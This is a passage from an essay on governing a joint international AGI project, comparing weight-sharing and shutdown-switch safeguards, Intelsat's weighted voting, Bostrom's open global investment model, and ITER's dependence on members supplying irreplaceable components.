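Two technical safeguards address this problem. Each founder would keep a part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If each founder could use the switches alone, New Zealand could shut down the data centres even though it could not veto a vote. This power would protect the other founders if the United States tried to seize the project, but it would also let New Zealand threaten a shutdown in an unrelated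 dispute.

Intelsat's record is better evidence for the voting rule than for enforcement. Members' votes depended on their use of the system, estimated at first from international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the vote and could not fall below 50.5. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed additional votes from other members. For only some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement later fell from 12.5 to 8.5 additional points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so they and the United States could approve a measure that the Europeans opposed.

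In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. They may have agreed on most things, or members who knew they would lose a vote may have seen little point in resisting. The organisation covered every continent with satellites by 1969, five years after its founding. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent.

The members' commitment to a single system held up less well. The first agreements did not allow regional satellite systems, but the 1973 agreements included a procedure for approving them, and by the 1980s Intelsat was competing with European and Arab systems. A rival satellite network mainly took customers from Intelsat, whereas a rival AI project could restart the race that the joint project was meant to prevent. The 1973 agreements were firmer on unpaid contributions, and a member three months late with its capital payment automatically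 lost its rights.

### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a looser arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, and people and states around the world could buy shares in them. He argues that this would spread the gains widely, and that it could begin soon because company law and stock markets already exist. Clubic reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026.

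Shareholders normally decide by majority, so no small investor could block a decision. Courts could also enforce investors' rights. But buying shares may give an investor very little control. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes in Meta with roughly an eighth of its shares, because some shares carry extra votes. The company's home government could also restrict foreign shareholders' rights, citing national security.

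Open investment does not create a safety commitment between rival companies, and shared ownership can make one harder to enforce. If E owns 10 per cent of A, it gains 1 unit from a breach worth 10 to A and loses 2 from a fine of 20. E therefore has a financial reason to protect A even if it does not depend on A's chips. But if A and B own large stakes in each other, each loses less when the other wins the race, so both have less reason to cut corners on safety. Competition authorities might object to this cross-ownership because it could also weaken ordinary commercial competition.

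### When every member supplies a different part

A member that the others cannot replace has power beyond what the voting rules give it. One example is ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, whose seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Its council must agree unanimously on matters such as the budget, and members contribute mostly by building components rather than paying money.

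The United States, for example, has built the central solenoid, the magnet at the core of the machine, although it pays only about 9 per cent of the construction cost. The US Congress cut ITER funding for 2008 from a requested $160 million to about $11 million. The other members did not expel the United States, and expulsion would have left them without the magnet. Russia also stayed in the project after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although the EU and the United States imposed sanctions on it. In early 2023 it delivered a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across.

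The ITER agreement limits members' ability to threaten to leave. No member could withdraw during the first ten years, and the EU, as host, cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its contribution to construction. But a legal claim to a missing component does little to help engineers who need the part to continue, and one late delivery can delay everyone. If each of seven members has a 95 per cent chance of delivering on time, independently of the others, the chance that all seven do so is about 70 per cent. In 2006 ITER's members expected to start the reactor around 2016. A revised schedule adopted in 2016 moved the date to 2025, and the 2024 plan put the start of research in 2034, after late deliveries, the pandemic and defects in important components.

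An AI project could have the same weakness if its data centre depended on Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory chips and American processors. Mutual dependence can discourage a member from cheating if the others can stop its supplies, but it also discourages them from punishing a member that supplies something they need. Founders can reduce the danger by having two members make each important component, or by requiring enough spare parts in advance to last through a dispute. ITER was able to move the manufacture of two sections of its vacuum vessel from Europe to South Korea because both were already making such sections. Duplicate suppliers cost more, and the most advanced lithography machines have only one supplier.
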